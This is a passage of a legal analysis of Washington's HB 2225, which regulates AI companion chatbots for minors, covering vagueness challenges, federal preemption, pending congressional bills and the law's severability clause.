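Companies complain that terms such as "excessive praise" are hard to apply. That is a constitutional problem only if the wording fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what the law forbids, or fails to give officials enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones, but less in laws that restrict speech, because people who are unsure what is forbidden tend to avoid lawful speech too.

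A law can leave a word undefined without being too vague. Most people know what it means to discourage someone from taking a break, for example. The meaning of "suggestive" is less clear. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against "indecent" online messages to minors, partly because the law didn't define the word and it was unclear what it covered. HB 2225's open-ended list of techniques adds to the vagueness.

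The state would emphasise that operators need only take reasonable measures and that most duties to minors depend on what the operator knows. A judge could also read the law narrowly, for instance by limiting "suggestive dialogue" to sexual advances. Federal judges can't settle what a state law means, so they could ask the Washington Supreme Court to interpret it before they rule.

### Existing federal law and the White House

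Federal law overrides state law when Congress says so or when the two conflict, a principle known as preemption. Of the existing federal statutes, operators are most likely to cite Section 230, which protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. It is a weak defence for a chatbot, because the operator's own system writes the reply.

President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order can't cancel a state law, and the task force would need legal grounds that a court accepts.

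The order's exception for child safety is limited. It says that the federal legislation the president's advisers were to draft should not override lawful state protections for children, but it doesn't bar the task force from suing over them. The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress would let states keep enforcing "generally applicable" child protection laws. An operator could argue that HB 2225 falls outside that wording because it applies only to chatbots, and the law's rules on suicidal adults aren't child safety rules.

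### What the bills in Congress would do

The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, has moved further than any other bill. The House passed it by 267 to 117 on June 29, 2026. It contains the SAFE BOTs Act, which would require a chatbot to tell minors that it is AI at the first interaction and whenever they ask, give them crisis resources if they raise suicide, and advise a break after three hours. The chatbot also could not falsely claim to be a licensed professional.

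Washington's stricter rules would survive the KIDS Act, which would override state laws only where they conflict with it and expressly allows greater protection for minors. An operator could comply with both laws by showing Washington's hourly notice and the federal break reminder. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), negotiators added the allowance for stricter state laws in a compromise the week before the vote.

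The bill would fill one gap in Washington's law. It protects users who a company "should have known" were minors, which could cover the 15-year-old who signed up with an adult birth date. But it defines a minor as someone under 17, so only the state law would protect 17-year-olds.

Senators have resisted the House package for other reasons. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, said the Senate wouldn't accept preemption of lawsuits against social media companies, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package. It includes "family accounts" that would let parents manage a child's use of chatbots, according to Birnbaum's *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (2026). The House and Senate would have to reconcile their versions before either could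 become law.

| Proposal | What it would do | Likely effect on HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE BOTs Act, in the KIDS Act | Require AI disclosures, crisis resources and break reminders for minors | Stricter state rules stay |
| GUARD Act, as introduced in October 2025 | Require age verification and bar minors from AI companions | Few conflicts; state rules would still matter for assistants outside its definition of a companion |
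| CHAT Act, as introduced in September 2025 | Require age verification, parental consent and alerts to parents about suicidal thoughts | Few conflicts; operators could follow both |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Freeze state laws on AI development for three years | Uncertain |

Senator Jon Husted, a sponsor of the CHAT Act, introduced another bill with Senator Andy Kim in July. It would require parental safeguards and ban romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The bill overlaps with Washington's law more than it conflicts with it.

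The Great American AI Act is a greater threat to HB 2225. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release. Washington could argue that its law regulates companies that offer chatbots, not those that develop them. A company could respond that it can't curb manipulation without changing how it trains its model.

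Congress will probably continue to face pressure for a broader override of state AI laws. Ambrose warned that nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety could produce a patchwork of rules that is hard for companies to follow. The KIDS Act left out a general override, but Senate Republicans were expected to take one up, according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*.

### What would survive if the manipulation bans fell

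Section 8 of HB 2225 is a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court finds one provision invalid. It also covers a provision's "application to any person or circumstance", so a judge could, for example, exempt romantic fiction from the rule on romantic bonds without striking down the whole rule.

If a court struck down all the manipulation bans, minors would keep the hourly notices, the limits on sexual content and the safeguard against chatbots claiming to be human. The crisis protocol and the Consumer Protection Act remedies would also remain. A court could instead remove only the rule on praise and leave the other seven examples. If it struck down the hourly schedule, minors would still get the three-hour notices that section 3 requires for everyone.

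Washington's courts don't follow a severability clause automatically. They ask whether the legislature would have passed the rest of the law without the invalid part, and whether what remains can still serve its purpose. HB 2225 should pass that test if its manipulation bans are struck down, because the statement of intent in section 1 mentions notices, sexual content and suicide prevention but not those bans. Judges have also blocked only parts of similar laws. In June 2026 one blocked Nebraska's age verification and parental consent rules for social media but kept a dashboard for parents, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).
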